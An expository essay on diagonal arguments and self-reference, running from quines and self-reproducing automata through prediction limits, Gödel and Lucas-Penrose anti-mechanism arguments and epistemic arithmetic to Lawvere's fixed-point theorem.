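Here `t` is the complete text of the three lines, and the program prints 59, the number of characters in that text, including the two line breaks. Any other computation could replace `len(t)`, as long as the programmer makes the same change in the template. In general, for every program g with two inputs, there is a program e that returns g(e, x) on input x. To derive this from the theorem, let f(p) be the program that computes g(p, x) on input x.

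### Copies in a grid and in a neural network

Some writers in the last century argued that no physical system could copy itself without destroying itself, as Wolpert recounts in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024). John von Neumann answered them by designing a self-reproducing machine. He began the design in the 1940s, and Arthur Burks completed and published it in 1966. The machine is a pattern in an infinite grid of cells, each in one of 29 states. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its neighbours.

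The pattern contains a constructor, which reads a description on a tape and builds whatever it describes, and a copier, which duplicates a tape without interpreting it. A control unit runs the two in turn. If the tape describes the constructor, the copier and the control unit, the machine builds a second set, copies the tape and attaches the copy to the new machine. The tape does not have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it. As in the quine, the machine uses one text both as instructions and as something to copy. Wolpert considers von Neumann's proof essentially identical to Kleene's. Von Neumann did not cite Kleene's earlier result, but Wolpert finds it hard to imagine that he did not know it.

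Chang and Lipson tried to train a neural network to reproduce its own weights. A network cannot output all its weights at once, because a final layer with A inputs and B outputs alone has A × B weights. They therefore numbered the weights and trained the network to return a weight when given its number. The network had 20,100 weights to reproduce. It did not have to reproduce the layer of fixed random numbers that carried the input into the network. That layer connected 20,100 possible inputs to 100 units, so it held about two million numbers.

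Before training, the sum of the squared errors in the network's predictions of its own weights was 90.16, and ordinary training reduced it to 32.10. Repeatedly replacing the weights with the network's predictions and then training again reduced it to 0.86, a typical error of 0.0065 per weight, compared with 0.067 before training. Without training between replacements, the weights quickly shrank to zero, which produces a network that reproduces itself perfectly but is useless. Another network, which also had to recognise handwritten digits, classified 90.41% of them correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on the digits. As training went on, the network with both tasks got better at recognising digits and worse at reproducing itself.

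The copy was close but never exact, so the network is not a quine in Kleene's sense. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) also objects that such networks depend on an indirect encoding to match outputs with weights, which makes it hard to call them truly self-replicating. The experiment matters more as history than as a test of the theorem, because a program that runs a neural network can already print its own source, including the weights, without any training.

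### The contrary agent

Suppose an agent must choose between left and right, and a predictor announces the choice beforehand. If the agent hears the announcement and does the opposite, the prediction is wrong, however much the predictor knows about the agent. The agent's response is a function that maps each forecast to a choice. A correct forecast would be a fixed point of this function, but the function swaps left and right, so it has no fixed point.

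Philosophers used arguments of this kind in the dispute about determinism. In a two-part 1950 article on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics, Karl Popper considered a predicting machine that belongs to the world it predicts. He argued that even in a world that obeyed classical physics, the machine could not answer every question about its own future states in advance, partly because it needs time to collect information about itself and is changed by doing so. Popper compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it. He concluded that classical physics does not make every event predictable from inside the world.

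In a 1960 article in the journal *Mind*, Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, focused on the agent's beliefs. Suppose a scientist calculates from the complete state of a woman's brain that she will choose tea. Her beliefs are part of that state, so if she came to believe the forecast, her brain would no longer be in the state the scientist used, and the forecast would lose its basis. The scientist might find another forecast that allows for this and would come true if she believed it. But its truth would then depend on her believing it, so she would not be mistaken to disbelieve it. MacKay inferred that no forecast of her choice has an unconditional claim on her assent, even if her brain is deterministic.

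The main reply is that the prediction fails only if the agent learns of it. A predictor who seals the prediction in an envelope can be correct every time. An onlooker who hears the announcement can also be correct every time, because the contrary agent reliably does the opposite. MacKay accepted that onlookers could predict the choice. The example therefore shows a limit on what a predictor can truthfully tell the agent, but gives no reason to think that the agent's behaviour is undetermined.

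Some forecasts come true even though people react to them. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, rejects an earlier claim that a forecast cannot account for the effect of people learning it, citing control theory. Suppose a published forecast of n guests brings 120 − n/2 people to a restaurant, because people avoid a crowd. A forecast of 80 then brings 80 people. A forecaster who knows how people respond can look for a fixed point like this one, and a correct public forecast is impossible only if none exists.

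Keeping a forecast secret may not be enough to stop a program from contradicting it. Let `predict` be any program that takes a program's text and always returns "left" or "right". By the recursion theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text, runs `predict` on it and returns the other option, so `predict` is wrong about that program. The program doesn't need to be told the forecast because it contains a copy of `predict`. If `predict` tried to find the answer by running the program, the program would run `predict` again, and neither would ever finish. To predict such an agent correctly, a predictor must also keep its method secret, or use more computing time than the agent has.

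### A diagonal argument with a clock

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 how much difference computing time makes. Their time hierarchy theorem states that machines with sufficiently more time can decide questions that machines with less time cannot. Let t(n) be a time limit that depends on the length n of the input and is easy to calculate, such as n² steps. The proof uses a program D that takes the text of a program p and does the following:

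1. Measure the length n of p's text and set a clock to t(n).
2. Run p on p's own text, taking one unit off the clock for each step of p.
3. If p returns an answer within those steps, return 1 if the answer is 0, and 0 otherwise.
4. If the clock runs out, return 0.

D always stops because of the clock. Suppose some program d gave the same answers as D and always stayed within the limit. Given d as input, D would run d to the end and return a different answer from d's. So no program that always stays within the limit gives the same answers as D.

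D needs more time than t(n), since it has to look up p's instructions and keep track of the time. In Hartmanis and Stearns's version, a little more than t(n)² was enough. A year later, Frederick Hennie and Stearns found a faster simulation, which reduced the extra time to a factor that grows like log t(n). So, for example, a machine can decide some questions in time proportional to n³ that no machine can decide in time proportional to n².

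The same idea rules out a general method for predicting programs much faster than they run. Suppose a program called `fast` could take any program p, input x and number t, and compute what p will have returned on x by step t, using only t/2 steps when t is large. One could then write a contrary program that takes t as its input, obtains its own text, runs `fast` to predict what it will itself have returned by step t, and returns something else. This adds only a little work to the t/2 steps that `fast` takes, so for large t the contrary program would finish before step t, and `fast` would be wrong.

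Particular programs can still have shortcuts. A program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes a million additions, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 at once. As with Rice's theorem, the argument does not rule out a predictor that may decline to answer, nor does it rule out one that only has to be right about most programs.

*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (Sung, 2026), a short paper by an independent scholar, tries to prove a stricter limit that applies to a single machine. Let A be a machine that may take at most T steps. Sung claims that any machine that decides whether A halts within T steps, including A itself, needs at least T + 1 steps, because it must follow A for T steps and then use another to give its verdict. Sung then defines an operation F that takes a table recording, step by step, whether a machine has halted yet, and adds the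 entry for one more step. Applying F repeatedly, starting from an empty table, gives longer and longer tables, and the complete infinite table is the least fixed point of F. Sung interprets this to mean that a bounded machine that repeatedly certifies its own halting always remains one step behind.

The claim about T + 1 steps is false as stated. The proof depends on the claim that, because A is arbitrary, the only way to find out what A does is to follow it step by step. It then applies this claim to one particular machine. A machine that prints "yes" and stops at once is a counterexample. Given a limit of 100 steps, it correctly certifies almost immediately that it halts within 100 steps.

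The theorem that no bounded machine reaches a fixed point of F is correct, but it follows from the definitions. Sung assigns a machine with bound T only tables that end at the entry for step T − 1, and F lengthens every such table. An ordinary program can find the infinite table's entry for step k by running the machine for k steps, so the table does not require infinite computation in the usual sense, contrary to what Sung suggests. The defensible limit is the one on `fast`, which applies to methods that must work for every program.

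### Observers inside the world they describe

Thomas Breuer proved in a 1995 article on self-measurement that no physical observer, even with unlimited time, can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The observer has to record the result in an apparatus that is part of the system. Breuer assumed that at least two states of the whole system differ only outside the apparatus. The record is the same in both, so it cannot show which state the system is in. For example, if the system consists of three on-off switches and the apparatus is two of them, there are only four possible records for eight states.

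Breuer's theorem applies to classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random, but not to an observer outside the system. Its proof is closer to a counting argument than to a diagonal argument, because it has no step like the flip.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) uses the flip again, in a general theory of devices that observe, predict or remember. Wolpert starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device has a setup, which includes the question and any data or program it receives, and a conclusion, "yes" or "no". Both depend on the history, since the device is part of the universe. The device infers a variable if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees that it answers correctly whether the variable has that value. For example, a computer infers whether the sky will be cloudy at noon if one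 setup makes it answer "yes" exactly when noon is cloudy, and another makes it answer "yes" exactly when noon is clear.

No device can infer every variable, because none can infer its own conclusion. If a device is asked whether its conclusion is "no", then answering "yes" is wrong because the conclusion is "yes", and answering "no" is wrong because the conclusion is indeed "no".

The question can also concern the future. In a deterministic classical universe, each state at 11 o'clock in which the device's display shows "yes" leads to a particular state at noon. At 10 o'clock, the device is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside the set of these noon states. The argument does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any limit on computing power. It holds even if someone gives the device the correct answer as data, because the device still has to display it. Wolpert concludes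 that, in this limited sense, Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that a sufficiently powerful intellect could foresee the whole future from complete knowledge of the present.

A second device may be able to infer what the first cannot. But Wolpert proves that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. If two such devices, Alice's and Bob's, could infer each other, some setup of Alice's would make its conclusion always match Bob's, and some setup of Bob's would make its conclusion always differ from Alice's. Because these setups are compatible, some history contains both, and in it the conclusions would have to both match and differ.

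These theorems are about guaranteed answers to every possible question. For any single variable, some possible device infers it, and Wolpert grants that the limits often have no practical relevance. In the proof, the variable that the device fails to infer is its own display. A second display on the same machine could report the first correctly, but a similar question about the second display would have no correct answer on that display.

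### A universe that simulates itself

In recent work, Wolpert uses Kleene's theorem to argue that a universe could contain a complete simulation of itself. He divides a universe into a computer and its environment, with time passing in discrete steps. He assumes that a program can calculate how the universe evolves and that the computer can run any program. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the whole universe at time t if the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program n.

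Wolpert uses the recursion theorem to avoid an infinite regress in which the computer must simulate itself simulating itself, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) counts a recursion of this kind among the constraints on simulating our universe exactly. By the theorem, for any fixed t, there is a program n that takes w as its input and computes g(t, w, n), where n is its own text. If the computer starts with this program and reads in the state of the environment, it calculates the state of the whole universe at time t, including its own state. The calculation needs only the program's text and the laws of physics, and it stops because g has a value for every t, w and n. Another program can construct n from t and the laws.

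However, the result is not a prediction, because Wolpert proves that the computer must finish after time t. If it finished by then, its memory at time t would hold a description of the universe at time t, including that same memory. The description would have to contain itself plus the state of the environment, so it would be longer than itself. The computer therefore works out a past state, and no contrary agent can use the result to falsify it. The delay also removes any conflict with Breuer's theorem, which concerns present states.

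Wolpert acknowledges that some simulations that meet the definition are barely simulations at all. A computer could record the initial state of its environment, do nothing but count until time t, and only then work out the environment's state at t. It could easily include its own state at t, because it would only have been counting.

The theorem establishes a logical possibility under assumptions that include a deterministic universe and a computer whose memory can always grow. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets them. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), the work offers no experimental tests or predictions. Wolpert also holds that if people ran such a simulation of themselves, there would be two identical instances of them, and asking which were the real ones would be meaningless. Kleene's theorem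 alone cannot establish this. It shows that a program's output can match a description of the universe that contains it. Whether a computer that calculates a description of a person thereby creates another instance of that person is a question for the philosophy of mind.

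## From 1951: can a machine know which program it is?

By Kleene's theorem, a program can work with its own complete text, but it may still be unable to prove that this is the program now running. The question of whether a machine could know this arose from a debate about human minds. On 26 December 1951, Gödel lectured to members of the American Mathematical Society on the philosophical consequences of his theorems. According to *The Ethics of Logic*, the lecture survived in manuscript and appeared in print in 1995.

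### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel compared what a machine can prove with what a human mind can prove. Actual people prove only finitely many sentences, so a machine could print them all. As Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the comparison therefore concerns what an idealised mind could prove in principle. Let K be the set of arithmetical sentences that such a mind can prove, and assume that all of them are true.

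Suppose some program lists exactly the sentences in K. Then K is a formal theory that proves only truths, so by the first incompleteness theorem some true sentence is missing from it. Its negation is false, so that is missing too, and no human proof could settle whether the sentence is true. Gödel concluded that either no machine matches the mind's mathematical output, or some problems of arithmetic cannot be settled by any proof a human mind can conceive, or both.

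He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the first alternative was true and the second false, but did not think he could prove either belief. In his view, either alternative would count against materialism. If the mind exceeds every machine, then its working cannot be reduced to the brain's, since the brain seems to be a finite machine. If there are unsolvable problems, then mathematics is not a human creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. That last premise is doubtful, since people invented the rules of chess and nobody knows whether White can force a win.

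### Lucas, Penrose and the need for consistency

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem proves the first alternative. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Any machine that proves theorems corresponds to a formal theory.
2. If that theory is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot prove.
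3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that the machine cannot.
5. This holds for every machine, so the human mind is not a machine.

Penrose went on to infer that consciousness arises from quantum processes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports.

Hilary Putnam had answered an earlier version of the argument in 1960, and his answer applies to step 3. Gödel's theorem shows only that the Gödel sentence is true if the theory is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To assert the sentence itself, the mathematician must also know that the theory is consistent. Feferman (1995) returned to consistency statements in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, a review of Penrose's second book. Lucas held that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency,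 but this doesn't establish whether a particular machine is consistent.

Koellner gives an example of how hard it can be to tell whether a theory is consistent. The Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, can be stated in arithmetic as a claim that every number passes a certain mechanical test. The example adds this claim to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis is false, some number fails the test, Peano arithmetic can prove this, and the new theory is inconsistent. If it is true, the new theory has only true axioms and is consistent. So anyone who could tell whether this theory is consistent would have settled the Riemann hypothesis. To assume that a mind can tell this for every theory is already to assume that it exceeds every machine.

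Lucas's method also fails if he applies it mechanically. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) presents a result of Stanisław Krajewski. Suppose that a program, given any machine with a consistent output, returns a sentence missing from that output. Some machine lists all the sentences the program ever returns. If that list were consistent, the program, given this machine, would return a sentence missing from the list, which is impossible because the list contains every sentence the program returns. So the list is inconsistent. A program that writes out Gödel sentences is an example. It also writes them for inconsistent theories, where they are false, and no program can determine which theories are consistent.

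Even when we know that a theory is consistent, we can't always add that fact to it without contradiction. The theory T′ is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent, so adding the true sentence Con(T′) produces a contradiction. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) makes the related point that a sentence can be false even if a consistent theory proves it equivalent to its own unprovability. T′ proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in T′, and it also refutes 0 = 1. It therefore proves that 0 = 1 holds if and only if 0 = 1 has no proof in T′, yet 0 = 1 is false. The sentence that Gödel's construction yields is still true, because the weak arithmetic behind the construction proves the equivalence.

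In his second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm". Koellner points out that this is a version of a conditional claim Gödel had already made: if a mind can know that a theory proves only truths, it can prove something the theory cannot. Mathematicians may still use a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

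### Benacerraf's reconstruction

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf tried to find out what Lucas's argument would establish if its gaps were filled. He first objected that Lucas uses "prove" in two senses. Maud, as Benacerraf calls the machine, cannot derive her Gödel sentence from her axioms, but neither can Lucas. Lucas can derive it in a stronger theory that has it as an axiom, and Maud can prove that it is a theorem of that theory. To have an advantage, Lucas must be able to establish every machine's Gödel sentence in a sense that is not tied to any one theory.

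Lucas had also imagined a contest in which a mechanist describes a machine and Lucas finds a sentence it can't prove. Benacerraf replied that winning every round would show only that Lucas can outdo any machine a human opponent can describe. A machine equivalent to Lucas might be too complicated for anyone to describe. Lucas answered that his argument was a scheme for refuting any specific version of mechanism someone proposes. If so, the argument doesn't refute a mechanist who holds that people are machines but does not say which ones.

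Benacerraf's own reconstruction has twenty steps, but its main idea is short. Let S contain everything that a thinker can prove, along with all its logical consequences. Whatever the thinker proves is true, so S is consistent. Since the thinker can follow this reasoning, the statement that S is consistent belongs to S. Now take a machine, given by its program, and let W be its output. Assume three things:

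- (a) The thinker can prove that W contains basic arithmetic.
- (b) The thinker can prove that everything in W is in S.
- (c) Everything in S is in W.

A contradiction follows:

1. By (b), the thinker can prove that W is consistent, because W is part of a consistent set.
2. With the program and (a), the thinker can turn this into the arithmetical sentence Con(W). So Con(W) is in S.
3. By (c), Con(W) is in W. By the second incompleteness theorem, W is then inconsistent.
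4. By (b), W is part of S, so S is inconsistent too, which contradicts the starting point.

The three assumptions therefore cannot all be true, but the proof does not show which to reject. Lucas would reject (c), that the machine can prove everything the thinker can. But a thinker might be a machine that cannot prove (a) or (b) about its own program. Benacerraf concluded that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

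Nobody can write down Con(W) from a sealed box that prints theorems, because that sentence contains the machine's program. Once the thinker has the program, it can write the sentence, and the limit then applies to every device running that program, even if the thinker doesn't recognise the program as its own. Benacerraf explained this to someone who concluded that psychology is impossible, because people could not fully understand anyone with the same output as themselves, but he declined to take sides.

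### The knower paradox

Benacerraf's reconstruction depends on the thinker's knowing that whatever it proves is true. This is knowledge of its own factivity, and it can lead to a contradiction even if nobody mentions machines. Let Know(y) be a predicate of sentence codes, and assume the following for every sentence A:

1. Know(⌜A⌝) → A. Whatever the knower knows is true.
2. Know(⌜Know(⌜A⌝) → A⌝). The knower knows this about itself.
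3. The knower knows basic arithmetic and everything that follows logically from what it knows.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is provably equivalent to "not Know(⌜D⌝)". If the knower knew D, then D would be true by factivity, and by the equivalence the knower would not know D, which is a contradiction. So the knower does not know D, and by the equivalence D is true.

So far, we have shown that D is true but the knower does not know it. The argument used only the equivalence, which arithmetic proves, and one case of factivity. The knower knows both, so by the third assumption it also knows their consequence D, which contradicts the conclusion that it does not know D.

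David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this paradox in 1960, in a study of the surprise examination puzzle. In 1963 Montague proved a similar result about necessity. The paradox does not arise for a provability predicate, because a consistent theory does not prove every sentence of the form "Prov(⌜A⌝) implies A".

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a further argument that is meant to work without knowledge of which machine one is. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, first sets out the easy case. If we know that we are sound, meaning that we reach only true conclusions, and also know that a theory F captures our reasoning, then we know that F is sound. We could then prove F's Gödel sentence, which F cannot. As Benacerraf had observed, however, a mechanist can deny that we know F captures our reasoning. Penrose therefore tried to get by with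 a supposition:

1. I know that my mathematical conclusions are true.
2. Suppose that I am equivalent to F, whether or not I know it.
3. Then F is sound, and it stays sound if one adds the statement that I am equivalent to F.
4. So the Gödel sentence of the extended theory is true, and the extended theory cannot prove it.
5. But I have just derived this sentence from the supposition that I am equivalent to F, and the extended theory should contain everything I can derive from that supposition.
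6. This is a contradiction, so I am not equivalent to F.

The problem is the first premise, which has to cover conclusions about the thinker's knowledge and about their own truth. If unrestricted, such a premise leads directly to the knower paradox, so the contradiction in step 6 gives no reason to reject the supposition in step 2. According to *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument.

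Gödel had hoped that a solution to such paradoxes would yield a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner tested this in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), using a system called DTK. Its truth predicate can apply to sentences that contain that predicate, as Penrose's argument requires, but its principles for truth are weak enough to avoid the liar paradox. Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. The system proves Gödel's disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either alternative, even with stronger principles for provability. Koellner also gives reasons to doubt that any plausible change in the theory of truth would help.

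### Reinhardt: a knower that cannot identify its program

*Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* (Horsten, 2005) quotes a report that Gödel was still asking in 1972 whether there was anything paradoxical about a machine that knows its own program completely. By the mid-1980s the logician William Reinhardt had made the question precise. To avoid the knower paradox, he treated knowledge as an operator that goes in front of a sentence, as "not" does, instead of a predicate that applies to the sentence's code. The diagonal lemma needs a formula that applies to codes, so it cannot produce D directly from this operator.

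His system, epistemic arithmetic, adds four principles about a knower to Peano arithmetic. The knower knows every truth of pure logic. It knows B if it knows both A and "if A then B". Whatever it knows is true. If it knows A, it knows that it knows A. The knower also knows these principles and the axioms of arithmetic. This is a very strong idealisation because, as Koellner remarks, most truths of logic contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. Koellner accepts it because it favours Lucas and Penrose, who want to show that the mind can do more than any machine.

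In this setting, a knower that is a machine cannot know which machine it is. Suppose that it could. It could then write a program p that takes the text of any program x and searches the knower's output for the sentence "x never stops on its own text". If p finds the sentence, it stops, and otherwise it searches for ever. So the knower knows that p stops on x exactly when the knower knows that x never stops on its own text. Now run p on its own text:

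1. If p stops, then the knower knows that p never stops on its own text. Whatever it knows is true, so p never stops, which is a contradiction. So p never stops on its own text.
2. The knower can go through step 1 itself, because it knows how p works and knows that its knowledge is factive. So it knows that p never stops on its own text.
3. In that case p finds the sentence in the knower's output and stops. This contradicts step 1.

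Treating knowledge as an operator doesn't avoid the diagonal argument, because a knower that has identified its own program can replace "I know A" with "this program lists A". That is a statement about codes, so the argument still applies.

### Carlson: knowing that one is some machine

Reinhardt distinguished three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that some machine has exactly the knower's output. The second is that the knower knows such a machine exists. The third is that the knower knows of a particular machine that it has this output. The difference between the second and third is like the difference between knowing that one of the keys on a ring opens a door and knowing which key does.

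The argument about p refutes only the strongest claim. Reinhardt proved that the weakest claim is consistent with epistemic arithmetic, even with a truth predicate for its sentences added. He conjectured the same for the middle claim, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. A truthful machine can therefore know that it is truthful and that it is a machine, but it cannot know which machine it is. It also cannot find out by searching through all programs, because by Rice's theorem no program can decide which programs produce exactly its output.

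Carlson's proof relies on deep results about the ordinals, which extend the whole numbers into the infinite. It splits knowledge into levels labelled by ordinals, then shows that one can erase the labels. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) traces the difficulty to the requirement that the machines know their own truthfulness. *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) proves a weaker version of the result with more elementary methods.

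Koellner takes these theorems to show that the early arguments by Lucas and Penrose fail. Their stated assumptions are all available in epistemic arithmetic with a truth predicate, and that system is consistent with the mind being a machine and even knowing that it is one. Proving that the mind exceeds every machine therefore requires a further assumption or a different framework. The theorems do not show that the mind is a machine, since a consistent claim can be false.

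### Alexander: a machine that knows its own code

In conversation with the philosopher Hao Wang, Gödel said that if a computer were equivalent to mathematical intuition, then either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly. Carlson's machine lacks the first kind of knowledge. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs one that lacks the second:

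1. For each number n, write down a set of axioms. They comprise arithmetic, Reinhardt's principles for knowledge except factivity, and the statement that the machine knows A exactly when program n lists A. Add that the machine knows each of these axioms.
2. From n, one can mechanically write a program that lists everything that follows from this set.
3. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n itself lists exactly those consequences.
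4. For this n, let the machine know exactly what follows from the axioms. The axiom that identifies it with program n is then true.

Alexander checks that the other axioms are also true. Everything that follows from the axioms is therefore true, so the machine is factive. But Alexander proves this from outside the machine. Factivity is not among the machine's axioms, and the machine does not know that all its knowledge is true.

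The machine can also write the program p from Reinhardt's argument. Step 1 still holds because the machine is factive, so p never stops on its own text. The machine cannot carry out step 2, because that requires knowing that it is factive. If it knew that p never stops on its own text, p would stop. So the machine knows its own program completely but does not know this simple truth about another program.

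Alexander reports that the machines in a sequence can all know their own programs and one another's, while each also knows that the earlier machines are truthful. A later machine can therefore know both an earlier machine's program and that it is truthful, though no machine can know both about itself. This answers part of the worry about psychology, since Benacerraf's limit concerns minds with the same output.

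### Which truths a machine can list

*Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper by Cantone, Omodeo and Savino, uses "self-identification" for a property of predicates, not for a machine's knowledge of which machine it is. A predicate K has this property for a class of sentences if a program can list everything K accepts, K accepts only truths, and K accepts every true sentence in the class. The main theorem is that such a predicate exists exactly when a program can list the true sentences of the class.

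Provability in Peano arithmetic is a suitable predicate for simple existence claims, such as "program x stops on this input". No suitable predicate exists for simple universal claims, such as "program x never stops on this input". For any candidate predicate K, applying the diagonal lemma to "K does not accept y" and then using the first half of the knower paradox yields a true universal claim that K does not accept. Cantone and colleagues show that this nonexistence result is equivalent to Gödel's first theorem for theories that prove only truths. There is also no suitable predicate for any more complex class of existential and universal claims.

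Cantone and colleagues use a different argument for the more complex existence claims. Listing the truths of such a class would require defining them with a simpler formula than is possible. They present this as a second kind of obstacle because the standard diagonal sentence does not have the right form. But the two obstacles seem to differ only in the choice of proof. One can choose a sentence D equivalent to "K does not accept the sentence 'there is a z such that D'", where z does not occur in D. The quoted sentence then has the right form, and the same diagonal argument shows that it is true but K does not accept it.

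The classification does not depend on what K knows about itself, so Carlson's and Alexander's machines each fail to know some simple universal truths. But it concerns whole classes of sentences and does not make any single truth unknowable. For a class containing only one sentence, such as the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, a suitable predicate exists trivially.

In the table below, everything the knower knows is true, and the knower knows arithmetic and the logical consequences of what it knows. Knowledge is an operator in every row but the first.

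| What the knower knows about itself | Consistent? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| That all its knowledge is true, with knowledge as an unrestricted predicate of codes | No | Kaplan and Montague |
| That all its knowledge is true, while it is in fact a machine | Yes | Reinhardt |
| That all its knowledge is true, and that it is some machine | Yes | Carlson |
| That all its knowledge is true, and which machine it is | No | Reinhardt |
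| Which machine it is, but not that all its knowledge is true | Yes | Alexander |

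## From 1969: Lawvere's theorem and what a diagonal argument requires

The contrary program, the liar sentence and the knower paradox all apply something to its own description and then reverse the result. In 1969 the American mathematician F. William Lawvere published a theorem about this common step. In a commentary added to the reprint of that paper, *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, Lawvere (2006) recalled that he had aimed to demystify the theorems of Gödel and Tarski by deriving them from some very simple algebra.

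For ordinary sets, a table can have a row for every function only if the functions have just one possible value. Lawvere's theorem covers more cases because the table needs rows only for functions of a chosen kind, such as those that preserve an order.

### The theorem

The theorem belongs to category theory. A category consists of objects and maps between them. If one map ends at the object where another starts, the two combine into a single map. Each object also has an identity map, which changes nothing when combined with another map. Sets and functions form a category, and so do ordered sets and the functions that preserve their order.

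Lawvere's argument also uses pairs and points. For each object A, there is an object A × A of pairs and a map from A to A × A that sends x to (x, x). A point of A is a map into A from an object that plays the role of a one-element set. For sets, the points of A are its elements.

Let E be a map from A × A to B. Suppose that for every map h from A to B, there is a point a of A such that

E(a, x) = h(x) for every point x of A.

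Then every map g from B to B has a fixed point, that is, a point b of B with g(b) = b.

In other words, if a permitted table has a row for every permitted function, then every permitted operation on its values has a fixed point. The proof for sets still works as long as the function h(x) = g(E(x, x)) is permitted. It is, because h duplicates x, applies E and then applies g, and all three steps are maps of the category. The table therefore has a row for h.

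Lawvere described the diagonal argument as "just the contrapositive of our theorem". If some permitted operation on B has no fixed point, then no permitted table has a row for every permitted function.

When fewer maps are allowed, the theorem requires rows for fewer functions and guarantees fixed points for fewer operations. For example, if 0 is ordered below 1 and only order-preserving maps are allowed, flipping 0 and 1 is excluded because it reverses the order. The remaining operations are the identity and the two constant maps, and each has a fixed point. The flip therefore can't be used to rule out a full table of zeros and ones in this category, though some other argument might.

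Lawvere first stated the theorem for cartesian closed categories, in which the maps from A to B form an object, and then observed that pairs are enough. Roberts (2021), in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, shows that the proof needs even less. One of his examples uses countably infinite sets and permits only functions that take each value finitely often. This rules out the function that picks out x from the pair (x, y), which Lawvere assumed was available, because infinitely many pairs begin with x. Duplication, which sends x to (x, x), is still permitted because it never takes a value twice. If F is a permitted function from A × A to the whole numbers, then F(x, x) + 1 is also permitted, and it differs from every row of F.

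The proof needs duplication, so it does not carry over directly to systems such as linear logic, which generally lets an argument use each assumption only once.

The theorem also compares functions only at points, so it can miss differences between them. Higuchi gives the example of a three-element set with a symmetry that fixes one element and swaps the other two, where every map must respect the symmetry. The fixed element is the only point, so two maps can agree at every point and still differ on the other two elements. Roberts concludes that, because the theorem ignores such differences, Lawvere's version is no more general than one about structured sets and the functions that preserve their structure.

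### Yanofsky's comparison

Yanofsky took that approach in 2003, restating the theorem in terms of sets and functions and applying it to a long series of results. In five of them, the parts of the argument are as follows:

| Result | Rows | Columns | Entry | Operation g | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | Sets of whole numbers on a proposed list | Whole numbers | 1 if the number is in the set, otherwise 0 | Swap 0 and 1 | The list leaves out a set |
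| Tarski | Formulas with one variable | The same formulas | The row's formula applied to the column's code | P becomes "not Tr(⌜P⌝)" | No consistent theory proves the whole truth schema |
| Gödel | Formulas with one variable | The same formulas | The row's formula applied to the column's code | P becomes "not Prov(⌜P⌝)" | Some sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability |
| Halting | Programs | Program texts | 1 if the program stops on the text, otherwise 0 | 0 becomes 1, and 1 becomes undefined | No program computes the whole table |
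| Kleene | Programs | Program texts | The program that the row's program returns | p becomes f(p) | Some program e behaves like f(e) |

In Cantor's theorem and the halting problem, g has no fixed point, so the table cannot have the property assumed for it. In Gödel's and Kleene's results, the table does contain the required row, so g has a fixed point. Tarski's theorem uses both directions. The diagonal lemma supplies a fixed point, the liar sentence, and applying the truth schema to that sentence gives a contradiction.

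Yanofsky states Tarski's conclusion as a limit on a theory's ability to express its own "theoremhood". This is wrong if taken literally, because the provability predicate Prov expresses theoremhood, although it doesn't satisfy the truth schema.

Other choices of g lead to further theorems. One of Yanofsky's examples comes from the logician Rohit Parikh. Let C be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "no proof of C has fewer than a trillion symbols". If a theory had a proof of C that short, checking that proof within the theory would refute C. A consistent theory therefore has no such proof, so C is true. The theory can still prove C at length, by checking that no string of fewer than a trillion symbols is a proof of C. Yet there is a short proof that C is provable. If C had no proof, it would have no short proof, and the long check would then prove it.

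Kleene's theorem also gives a quicker proof of Rice's theorem. Suppose a program could decide whether any given program computes a function with some property. Choose a program a with the property and a program b without it. Let f(p) be b if p has the property, and a if it does not. By Kleene's theorem, some program e computes the same function as f(e). But e has the property exactly when f(e) lacks it, which is a contradiction.

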